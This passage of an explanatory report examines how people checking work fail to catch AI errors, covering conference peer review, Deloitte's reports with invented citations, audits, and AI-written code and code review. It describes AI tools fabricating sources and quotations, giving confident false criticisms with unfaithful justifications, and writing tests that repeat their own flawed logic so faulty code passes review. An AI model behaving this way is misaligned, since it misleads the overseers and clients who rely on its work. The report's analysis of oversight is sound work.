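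ICLR checked submissions to its 2026 conference for false references before accepting papers. Its software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs checked all of them again. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. ICLR rejected the papers with confirmed hallucinations and allowed their authors to appeal.

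This is a good safeguard against false accusations, since each person could look for the cited work without relying on the previous person's opinion. It does less to stop false references, because nobody rechecked the papers that the software passed, so any false reference it missed was left to the ordinary reviewers. The check also would not catch a real paper that does not support the author's claim, like the four real but irrelevant cases in the *Shahid* brief.

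Even so, conferences have little excuse for not running such a check. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of a scan at about $0.04 per paper. Scanning all of ICLR's submissions would cost about $800, and people would also need time to examine the flags.

False statements in reviews are much harder to catch this way, because the evidence may be anywhere in a long paper. Song and colleagues built a system that breaks a reviewer's comment into separate claims and compares each with the paper. Given one false comment and one correct one, it rates the false one as more suspicious 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing. An area chair who checked the comments it flagged would spend most of her time on correct ones.

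### AI help for reviewers

There is a good case for letting reviewers use AI, and some of the best evidence comes from ICLR. In a randomised trial at the 2025 conference, covering more than 20,000 reviews, an AI system commented on reviews that people had written, and the reviewers decided what to change. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. According to Kim, Deng and colleagues, the revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which version they were reading found them more informative. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) reports that reviewers in the feedback group also wrote longer replies to authors.

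Each reviewer in this trial had to form her own opinion before the AI system commented on it. She could still accept a bad suggestion, and a more informative review is not necessarily more accurate. But she was less likely to submit criticisms of a paper she had not read.

AI can also find problems that people miss. In the study of *Nature* papers, 26% of the AI models' criticisms did not appear in any human review, and about 82% of those were correct. That is a strong argument for adding an AI review to the human ones.

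It is a weaker argument for replacing several human reviewers. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared criticisms by different reviewers of the same paper, about 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. If three reviewers consult similar chatbots, they may all raise the same false criticism, and an area chair may take their agreement as confirmation. The researchers didn't measure how often reviewers shared mistakes, so we don't know how common such correlated errors would be.

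Conferences can get some of the benefit of AI feedback without asking a reviewer to vouch for it. ICML reported that, before its deadline, about 4,500 papers received AI feedback that only their authors could see. An author can ignore a false criticism of her own paper. In the ICML survey, 54% of respondents supported a trial of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones. From the label, the area chair would know that no reviewer had checked the claims, although she could still adopt a claim as her own by repeating it in her metareview.

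NeurIPS planned a more informative experiment for 2026. Reviewers who agree to take part use AI with different amounts of guidance, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which arrangement produced them. The organisers record all the reviewers' questions and the AI model's answers. If they also compared the finished reviews with the papers, they could trace a false statement back to the model's answer and see whether the reviewer had questioned it before submitting.

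## AI errors in consultants' assurance reports and financial audits

Consultants and auditors check other people's work for a fee, unlike courts and conferences, which do it as part of their own business. In an assurance review, a client hires an outside firm to examine a system or a set of accounts and report whether people can trust it. The firm is an overseer, and readers rely on its report because they cannot do the examination themselves.

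Firms produce financial audits and consultants' assurance reports under very different rules. The law requires most large companies to have a statutory audit, in which an auditor gives an opinion on the company's accounts. Auditors must follow published standards and keep a file of their evidence, which a regulator may inspect. A consultant who reviews a government computer system may call the result assurance without following those standards. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), for example, Deloitte wrote on the second page that the work was advisory, that it had not followed Australia's auditing and assurance standards, and that it expressed no opinion under them.

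### Deloitte's review of an Australian welfare system

Unemployed Australians must attend appointments and look for work in return for their benefits. If they don't, a mostly automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework gives them demerit points and suspends their payments. In the last quarter of 2024 it covered about 641,000 people a month, and about 30% of cases led to a suspension. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the system, hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine whether it worked as law and policy required. The contract was worth A$440,000, or about US$290,000, according to Newsday (2025).

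Deloitte delivered the Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a longer Final Report on 4 July. Its main conclusion, which was awkward for its client, was that it could not provide assurance that the system operated lawfully. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare body, used this conclusion to argue for scrapping the system in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*.

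Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. According to *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution* (Shmatko, Esau and Cui, 2025), he came across a reference to a book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford and knew at once that she had not written it. He contacted the Australian Financial Review, which reported on 22 August that at least half a dozen references were to works that do not exist.

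Rudge then found an invented court quotation. The Final Report quoted "Justice Davis" on the government's burden of proof in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about an earlier automated scheme that had wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025) reported that the judge's name is Davies and that her orders contain neither the quotation nor the two paragraphs Deloitte cited for it. The case ended in orders that both sides had agreed to, so there was no judgment.

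Shmatko and his colleagues at GPTZero listed 20 of the Final Report's 141 citations as probable hallucinations. These 20 refer to only 13 works, and Deloitte cited one of them, Burton Crawford's supposed book on the welfare agency Centrelink, six times. DEWR's staff queried nearly 60 entries across the two documents, but many queries were about minor errors, such as a wrong date.

### How the false sources got in

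Deloitte gave its explanation in a letter of 2 September that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. After finishing the review, its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI tool, for two publishing tasks: shortening a summary of *Amato*, and completing and formatting the citations. For the citations, staff entered their source list, the draft citations and an instruction to follow a style guide. Deloitte's investigation confirmed that the tools had introduced errors into the citations.

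Deloitte admitted this in a confidential letter, although Shmatko and colleagues wrote that it never did. The evidence that AI produced the errors is therefore strong for the citations and slightly weaker for the quotation, because Deloitte did not trace that error to a tool.

The formatting explanation fits some of the errors better than others. Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar, published an article in the journal issue that Deloitte cited, but its title was different. Burton Crawford co-wrote a chapter in a 2021 book from the publisher that Deloitte named, and an AI tool could have mistakenly turned this into a book of her own. But Deloitte cited passages of the supposed book between pages 45 and 125, a much wider range than a single chapter normally covers.

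The explanation is least convincing for the reference to Carolyn Adams. Deloitte had cited her for an article about social security and the regulation of behaviour. It replaced this with her article on the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office, which came from a different journal and year. A tool that was only formatting citations seems unlikely to have turned one into the other.

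Deloitte sent DEWR these replacements on the evening of 22 August, about seven hours after DEWR passed on the journalist's questions. Janina Boughey, who co-wrote some of the replacement works, told the Australian Financial Review that they did not support one of the points at all and might support two others only in a general way. Burton Crawford agreed, and was not convinced "that the initial report simply cited the wrong publications". If Deloitte still had the original source list, its staff should have been able to find what each footnote was meant to cite. The poor fit of the replacements suggests that some of the claims never had a specific source, although haste may also explain it.

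### What Deloitte disclosed and refunded

DEWR published a revised Final Report in October 2025. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a republished Australian Financial Review story, Deloitte added a disclosure that it had used a set of tools licensed and hosted by DEWR and based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

DEWR had assessed and approved these tools for analysing the welfare system's computer code, and they were not the ones Deloitte had blamed for the errors. When Deloitte listed its revisions for DEWR on 26 September, it mentioned the disclosure about the code analysis but not the use of AI on the citations or the *Amato* summary. A reader of the revised report could easily conclude that an approved tool had caused the errors.

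Deloitte had also told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. Deputy secretary Tania Rishniw disputed this in correspondence that DEWR (2025) released. She wrote on 8 September that Deloitte had apologized for "poorly transcribed citations and references" but had never told her department that AI was the cause. She asked for a refund of the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because the report had not met professional standards and Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

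The Department of Finance told senators in October that Deloitte's refund was A$97,587, about 22% of the contract, and that the department had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

### Who checked the references

The false references passed at least two sets of checkers before publication.

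| Stage | What the checkers did | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's project team | Reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors | Probably nominal |
| Deloitte's senior review | Did not follow the appropriate processes, as the firm later admitted | Skipped, at least in part |
| DEWR, before publication | Reported broken links and missing page numbers | Nominal |
| DEWR, after the complaints | Looked up the references one by one | Real, but inconsistent |

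Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it trains its staff to compare AI output with the source material. In this case they could have done so easily, because they had given the tool a complete source list. Anyone who compared the finished footnotes with that list would have noticed the extra book, unless it was already on the list, in which case the error arose earlier than Deloitte's explanation implies. The Statement of Assurance cited the same book on 18 June, so Deloitte issued the error twice in just over two weeks.

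Less is known about the partners. The firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologized on 14 October in a letter published by Parliament, and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). She did not say which processes, or whether a partner had read the footnotes before approving the report.

DEWR's check is better documented. A second set of documents released by DEWR (2025) includes a 1 July email in which an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems in the draft, most of them broken links in footnotes. The official had clearly checked the footnotes with some care, but a reference to a non-existent book has no link to break, so it passes this kind of check more easily than a real web page with a typo in its address. Other officials may have read the references for content, but the email mentions only their format.

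DEWR had a reasonable excuse for missing the errors, as it was paying Deloitte for expertise and had little reason to repeat the research. But it was well placed to catch some of them. The report cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which contains the rules the system is supposed to apply. A departmental lawyer could have quickly found that those sections do not exist.

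After the complaints, DEWR's staff tried to find every reference and recorded the results in a table, but they treated identical errors differently. Deloitte had given the wrong number for a 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. DEWR's staff flagged the mistake in several footnotes and marked the same citation as accurate in two others. They also passed a citation to a real book, though Deloitte later changed the page numbers it cited, which suggests they were mainly checking whether works existed.

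GPTZero's software accepted the false title of Carney's article because it found that title online, in DEWR's table of Deloitte's errors. A check that only looks for a matching title can accept a false source when the match comes from a warning about that source.

Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed what the firm called a comprehensive independent review. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the Final Report, described the resulting changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The current version of the page records a further update on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", but does not explain what the corrections were.

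DEWR now has a framework for assessing how outside organizations use AI, but an assessment alone would not have prevented the errors in Deloitte's report. DEWR had already assessed the tool for analysing code, and the false citations came from tools that Deloitte used later without telling the department. DEWR could guard against false citations by requiring consultants to supply a copy or a link for every source, and by having someone open a sample of them before it pays.

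### Whether the findings still stand

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. This is close to the Indian High Court's argument that a right result excuses a false source. Deloitte's position is easier to defend in one respect, because a court's order depends heavily on legal authorities, whereas Deloitte based much of its review on computer code, interviews and internal documents rather than academic literature.

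On 22 August, Deloitte wrongly assured DEWR that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. The invented quotation was in the body of the report, and Deloitte accepted this a month later when it rewrote the summary of *Amato*. The claim that the report's findings stand therefore has to be checked separately for each finding.

| Part of the review | Problem with the source | Other support |
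|---|---|---|
| Deloitte could not give assurance that the system operated lawfully | None known in the main evidence | Code analysis, interviews and internal documents |
| The account of *Amato* | Invented quotation and the citation of an unrelated migration case | The real court orders, which contain less than Deloitte claimed |
| The recommendation for an overall system development strategy | False title for Carney's article, which has a different argument | Deloitte's own reasoning about the system's rigid design |
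| The comparison with other countries | DEWR could not find an article on Sweden | Real publications on Denmark, the Netherlands and the UK |

The main conclusion looks sound. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, an independent investigation of the same system, found that cancellations of income support under the framework were not lawful, as Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review* noted. The investigation covered cancellations, but not everything Deloitte examined.

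The recommendation for a development strategy also does not depend on Carney. Deloitte argued that a flexible, modular system would make it easier to bring in human assessment for complicated cases, and readers can judge that argument on its merits. But by citing Carney, whose article criticizes rigid conditions on welfare, Deloitte gave the impression that a leading scholar had argued for its software design.

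The international comparison is more open to doubt, because Deloitte could not learn how Sweden treats its unemployed by inspecting Australian computer code and needed a real source for anything it wrote about Sweden. The comparison may well be right, since DEWR's staff found most of the sources for it. Brookes, in *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*, reported it as a finding that stood out.

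An ordinary reader could not have worked much of this out, because many of the most important footnotes refer to interview records and documents "held on file", which the public cannot see. DEWR's staff marked these as accurate too, without recording whether they had opened them. The academic references were among the little evidence that outsiders could check, and about one in seven of the report's citations was probably hallucinated. The private evidence may be much better, but readers have to trust Deloitte on that.

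The revision did not make the report much easier to test. Deloitte sent DEWR marked-up copies showing every change, in an email headed "Not for distribution". In the revised Statement of Assurance, it replaced two references to academic literature, one of them Burton Crawford's supposed book, with nine others, all real. The footnote citing them supports only the claim that Deloitte reviewed the literature, and readers cannot tell whether its staff read them before reaching their conclusions in June.

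Deloitte also widened its disclaimer. In the June version, it wrote that it had not independently verified information from DEWR. In the September version, *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte added academic literature and expert interviews to the sources it had "not attempted to verify". It probably meant that it could not vouch for other people's research, but after this episode readers needed to know that someone had at least opened the sources.

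### Newfoundland and Labrador, and the cases of 2026

In November 2025, journalists found similar errors in a report that Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The province had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the report, a plan to deal with shortages of health workers. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), the plan cited made-up papers to support claims about cost-effectiveness and credited real researchers with work they had not done. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the report.

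Deloitte was checking a government system in Australia, but in Canada it was advising a government, so the province was the overseer, responsible for checking the plan before publishing it as a basis for policy. No public information shows whether provincial officials looked up the references. The false papers may have mattered more than most of those in the Australian report, because a claim that one way of staffing hospitals is cheaper than another depends directly on the studies behind it.

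The province released the plan in May 2025, before the Australian errors became public, so Deloitte could not have learned from them when it wrote the plan. But three months passed between Rudge's discovery of those errors and the discovery of the Canadian ones. Deloitte's national firms are separate legal entities, which may be why nobody in Canada found and corrected the references during that time.

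Other large firms were also embarrassed by their reports in 2026. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others objected that its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero attributed the errors to AI. PwC published several reports with invented citations and footnotes between 2024 and 2026, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*. In November, critics accused Accenture of publishing research with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

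The firms published these reports to market their expertise. No client had hired them to check anything, so these are not cases of an overseer adopting an error. The reports do show that a famous firm's name on a document doesn't guarantee that anyone there looked up the references.

A false reference does not prove that a firm used AI. Marcus and Oransky, who run the website Retraction Watch, found that a KPMG Australia publication cited a nonexistent book chapter and listed them as its co-authors. They checked about 20 of the publication's other references, found that the works existed, and concluded that the false reference was "a single error of unclear provenance".

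### Statutory audits of company accounts

None of these cases involved a statutory audit. Deloitte, KPMG and PwC are among the world's largest auditors, but their audits do not necessarily contain similar errors, because auditors work under stricter rules. They must obtain evidence for their conclusions, often from outside the company, such as a bank's confirmation of a balance. In audits of listed companies, a second partner who did not work on the audit must review the important judgments. Many false statements in an audit would also be easier to detect than a false footnote in a consultant's report, because they would conflict with the figures in the accounts.

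An AI error could get through an audit's internal review. Suppose a junior auditor asks an AI tool to summarize a 200-page loan agreement, and the tool wrongly reports that the bank cannot demand early repayment. The junior puts the summary in the working papers, the file of evidence behind the audit. A manager and a partner read the summary and find it clear, but neither opens the agreement. The audit firm then approves accounts that show the loan as long-term debt when the bank could demand the money next month.

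In this example, several people have nominally checked the same sentence. The published opinion would be wrong, but audit opinions consist largely of standard wording, so the false sentence would not appear in it and an outsider like Rudge would have nothing to look up.

Regulators can see working papers, but they inspect only a sample of audits each year. An inspector who reads the same summary as the partner may miss the error for the same reason. Even if she finds it, the public may never hear of it. The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, does not name the audited companies in its inspection reports, and may describe the problem only as a failure to obtain enough evidence about a loan. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that auditors do not adopt AI errors.

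Audit firms may not know how AI affects the quality of their audits. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published a review of how the six largest British audit firms approve automated tools, including AI. It found that the firms had procedures for testing tools before staff could use them, but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. In the United States, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported in July 2024 that firms were using generative AI mostly for administration and research, and expected people to supervise the results as they would any other work. That report is now too old to be a reliable guide to how auditors use AI.

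Testing a tool before release is useful, but it cannot show what happens when a tired auditor uses the tool in the busy season. Deloitte's consultants in Australia had an in-house tool and training in its limits, and they still cited a book that does not exist.

A firm could measure how often its AI-written audit summaries contain serious errors without publishing anything confidential about its clients. It could take a random sample of summaries from finished audits, have auditors who have not seen them write their own from the original documents, and compare the two versions. If it found no serious errors in 300 summaries, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Regulators could ask each firm for its estimated error rate and the number of errors its ordinary reviewers had already caught.

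## Human review of AI-written code and of AI review comments

Programmers do much of their checking in public, unlike auditors, whose working papers are private. On GitHub, a website for sharing code, anyone can open a public project and read what reviewers wrote about each change.

A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, which shows the lines she wants to add or remove and explains their purpose. Colleagues comment on it and may ask for corrections, while software builds and tests the new version. Once a reviewer approves the change, someone merges it into the shared code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the formal inspections of the 1970s, when trained moderators led small teams through the code with checklists. Pull requests are much less formal, and reviewers usually finish within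 hours or a day.

A human reviewer can endorse an AI error in two ways. She may approve faulty code submitted by a coding agent, an AI tool that writes whole changes. Or she may pass on the mistakes of an AI tool that reviews code, either by repeating its complaint about a fault that does not exist or by approving a faulty change because the tool found nothing wrong. That approval repeats the tool's mistake even if a person wrote the code.

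### An experiment with ChatGPT's reviews

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how starting from an AI review affects a human reviewer. They recruited 29 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience and planted 48 faults in twelve short programs. The programs were six projects, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe, each written in both Java and Python.

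The programmers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they had no help. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT's paid version, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this review themselves and used ChatGPT to reword it, but told the programmers that it came from AI.

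| Result | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on in all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average. Programmers who started from one of these reviews did no better than those who started without one, so they found few of the faults that ChatGPT had missed. One of these was a serious fault in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

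The AI reviews also changed where people looked. A typical reviewer with ChatGPT's help commented on about as many lines as one without it, but the aided reviewers tended to pick the same lines as each other, so together they covered 23% fewer. If a project requires two people to approve a change and both start from the same AI review, they are likely to miss the same faults.

Many of the additional issues were minor. Two programmers outside the experiment rated issues from 1 (optional) to 3 (serious enough to block approval). The planted faults averaged 2.2, the additional issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and those that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6.

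The AI reviews did not save time either. Reviewers took somewhat longer with them, though the differences were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues thought reviewers spent this time reading and double-checking the comments, which suggests that people did not simply accept them.

On average, reviewers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Some of those issues were planted faults that reviewers were right to keep, and the outside programmers rated how serious an issue was, not whether it was real. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI reviews steer attention than that people adopt false comments.

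The study was also small. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted fault was almost exactly zero, but the standard error is large enough that the review could have halved the odds or doubled them. If unaided reviewers find a fault half the time, reviewers with ChatGPT's help might find it anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the time.

Current models would find many faults that GPT-4 missed. But better reviews may not stop people's attention from narrowing, because reviewers who received a list of every planted fault also covered fewer lines than unaided reviewers. This did no harm in the experiment because the list was complete. In real work, nobody knows whether the list is complete, and a reviewer who has seen many good lists has less reason to look further. Tufano and colleagues recommended that people inspect the code themselves before they see the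 AI review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests newer AI reviewers on finding bugs, still cites their experiment as a reason for caution.

### AI comments in everyday use

AI review has since become routine. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's report that Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews and that AI agents take part in more than one in five reviews on the site.

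Programmers do not accept most suggestions from AI code reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites an earlier finding that programmers leave 60% to 70% of AI comments unresolved.

It is mildly reassuring that programmers reject five AI suggestions in six, since this means they don't pass on everything they receive. But they may ignore many of the comments without reading them, and only the suggestions they adopt could do harm. The AI suggestions they adopted made the code longer and more complex than the human ones did. The added complexity makes the next review harder, even though it isn't an error.

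A false comment is more dangerous if it sounds precise. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that programmers, especially less experienced ones, were more likely to act on AI comments that were short and specific. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models, when asked whether code met its requirements, often rejected correct code. More elaborate instructions could make this worse and lead a model to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation that did not reflect how it had reached that verdict. A beginner who receives a specific, well-argued complaint about correct code may well change it unnecessarily.

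Experienced reviewers also encounter false AI comments. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the problems with AI review included wrong feedback from tools that lacked information about a project's unwritten rules or did not account for relevant code outside the pull request.

The adoption rate of AI review suggestions does not measure how often people pass on AI errors. To measure that, someone would have to sample adopted suggestions and check whether the fault each one reported was real.

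### Approvals of AI-written changes

Far more data exists on the code that agents write. The public AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests from coding agents in 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Many researchers use parts of it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 agent pull requests that popular projects had either merged or rejected. The projects had merged 6,774, or 61%.

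*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes earlier comparisons in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. The difference remained when researchers compared changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same authors' other work on the same projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. So reviewers do not approve everything an agent submits, but a project can reject 39% of agents' changes and still approve faulty ones, particularly if it rejects many because they duplicate other work or fail automatic tests.

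Approvals are also fast. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged agents' changes faster than human ones in every month it studied. This does not prove that anyone skipped a check, because the change may be small, or the person who asked the agent for it may have read it before opening the pull request. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev does not distinguish agents acting on their own from those directed by a person. A slow approval does not prove careful review either, since a pull request can wait unread for three days before someone approves it in a minute.

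The share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review fell from more than 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. But a recorded review may not involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 12,975 agent pull requests that had received a review. AI agents alone had reviewed 59% of them, people alone 10%, and both 31%. Part of the fall may therefore come from AI tools checking each other's work. But a person can also read a change carefully and merge it without leaving a recorded review.

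Estimates of how often people comment on AI-written pull requests differ widely. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, 1,249 of the 11,048 pull requests, or 11%, had no human comment. This figure combines merged and rejected pull requests, but at most 18% of the merged ones could have had no human comment. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found reviewer feedback on 7,408 of 33,596 pull requests, which leaves 78% without any. Both samples come from AIDev, but the larger one includes less popular projects and undecided pull requests, and the two studies may have counted human comments differently. We therefore don't know, even roughly, how many AI-written changes people merge without comment.

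Approval rates, comments and merge times also don't measure what happens after the merge. To find out how often an approval was wrong, researchers have to follow the merged code, count how often programmers reverse or repair it, and compare that rate with the rate for similar human-written code.

Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* cites Intercom, a software company that lets AI approve 19% of its pull requests. Intercom's releases doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%, so downtime per release fell by about two-thirds. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and downtime does not capture faults that give wrong results without stopping the service. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in such results because it sells the models that do these reviews.

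Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, explains why companies want to automate approval. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. A reviewer who used to read code for five hours a week would now need 40. Anthropic therefore reserves human review for regulated or critical code and has people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward risky changes. Outsiders would learn more from the number of errors these people find, if Anthropic published it, than from merge times.

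### Moonwell's mispriced token

Moonwell lends cryptocurrency to people who deposit other cryptocurrency as collateral. One of the tokens it accepts, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 units of the currency ether in early 2026, or roughly $2,200. To price the token in dollars, the software had to multiply this exchange rate by the dollar price of ether. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes the company's post-mortem, which says the software used only the exchange rate, so it valued each token at $1.12.

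If a borrower's collateral no longer covers the debt, this kind of lender lets outsiders repay part of the loan and take the collateral. At the false price, loans backed by cbETH looked almost worthless. Outsiders took 1,096 tokens, worth about $2.4 million, and many borrowers lost most or all of their cbETH collateral. Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million in bad debt.

The company's monitoring systems detected the wrong price, and Moonwell restricted new loans. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and outsiders could keep taking collateral in the meantime.

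The evidence that AI was involved comes from the pull request, which lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author with one of Moonwell's main contributors. The label does not show which of them wrote the faulty line, and Protos does not identify who approved it. A nominal check could have missed the fault, because the exchange rate was correct and the code would have looked reasonable to anyone who did not ask whether the result was in dollars.

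Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy told readers of the code not to make too much of who or what wrote it. He argued that automated tests catch errors like this whether the code comes from a person or an AI tool, but Moonwell had no test to check whether the price was sensible.

### Checks that run the code

A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. Moonwell could have used a test to reject any change that valued cbETH at less than, say, $500. The number converter in Tufano's experiment should turn 255 into FF, but with the wrong base it produces 377, so a one-line test would expose the fault. A reviewer has to notice one wrong number among more than a hundred lines of code, but a test like this catches the error no matter how tired the reviewer is.

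Type checks reject code before it runs if it uses text where the program needs a number or calls a function that does not exist. A program that calls an invented function therefore will not build, which makes the error much less dangerous than an invented court case. In languages that do not require type checks, such as Python, the error may appear only when the program reaches that line. A type check would not have caught Moonwell's error, because 1.12 and 2,200 are both numbers.

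Invented software packages are a more serious problem. Kalache's *From Vibes to Outages* (2025) warns of "slopsquatting", in which an attacker publishes malicious code under a package name that AI tools tend to make up. Because the package then exists, a program that uses it builds normally.

Staged releases can catch errors that nobody thought to test for. A company releases a new version to a small share of users first and extends it to the rest only if no problems appear. It may also put the new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns the code off without another release. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on a worldwide outage in June 2025, which followed a code change that had neither a feature flag nor proper error handling. A policy update with blank fields spread to every region within seconds and crashed the software. The outage was not an AI case, but feature flags can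 also protect users from errors in AI-written code.

Amazon's March 2026 outages are weaker evidence about AI-written code than the headlines suggested. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the phrase before a meeting. Amazon denies that AI-written code was involved in any of the incidents. Tech Brew (2026) described a rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes, but the rule remains unconfirmed because Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements.

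Amazon acknowledges that one engineer followed wrong advice an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This was an error of commission, though not an approved code change. The company added that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have, a kind of failure that staged releases are supposed to prevent.

Judges have no equivalent of these checks, except software that confirms cited cases exist. A judge can't run an order to test its reasoning, or apply it to 1% of litigants first. Faulty code is also usually easier to undo, because a company can often restore the previous version within minutes, whereas setting aside the order in *Payne* took nearly eight months. But a faulty code change can reach every user at once, while an order mainly affects the parties to one case.

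### A bug that passed reviews and tests

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a faulty change that Anthropic released to Claude Code on 26 March 2026. The change was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude lost its record of why it was doing things, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

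The change had passed several human and automated reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. A test that reopened an old session, sent one message and confirmed that the old reasoning was gone would have passed, because the fault began with the next message. A staged release might not have helped much either, since Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback.

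Anthropic does not say whether AI wrote the change, though this is quite likely given how much of its code Claude writes. There is better evidence of an AI error in the review, where the automated reviewers wrongly cleared the change. We don't know whether the human reviewers relied on that review or missed the bug independently.

During its investigation, Anthropic had two versions of Claude review the faulty pull requests again, with access to the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not, which suggests that more context was not enough without a better model. Anthropic is now giving its AI reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, which addresses one of the complaints in *Level Up!*. But a single success on a known bug is weak evidence that the new reviewer works well. To judge it, we would also need to know how many correct changes it wrongly criticizes.

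### Tests written by the same AI

Coding agents can write the tests as well as the code. Kalache warned of AI-generated tests "that mirror flawed logic". If an agent mistakenly writes Moonwell's software to report the exchange rate, it may also write a test that expects 1.12. The code passes because the test repeats the mistake, and the reviewer takes the pass as confirmation that the code is correct.

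It is unclear how often this happens, but an example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose an agent misunderstands the task in 5% of its changes, and independently written tests catch 80% of those errors. Then 1% of all changes remain wrong. If the agent writes the tests itself and repeats its misunderstanding in the tests for 70% of the faulty changes, those errors all pass. Even if its tests catch 80% of the remaining errors, 3.8% of all changes are still wrong, and the reviewer sees the same list of passed tests in both cases.

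Having a person write every test would avoid this but would give up much of the time that agents save. Ohtamaa noted that Claude could have written the missing price test itself, and he is right that an AI-written test can be useful. Where the expected answer comes from matters more than who writes the test. A test written by the same agent is still an independent check if it compares Moonwell's price with an outside market price, but not if it calculates the expected price with the agent's own formula. A reviewer who is short of time might therefore do better to read the tests before the code and find out where each expected answer came from.

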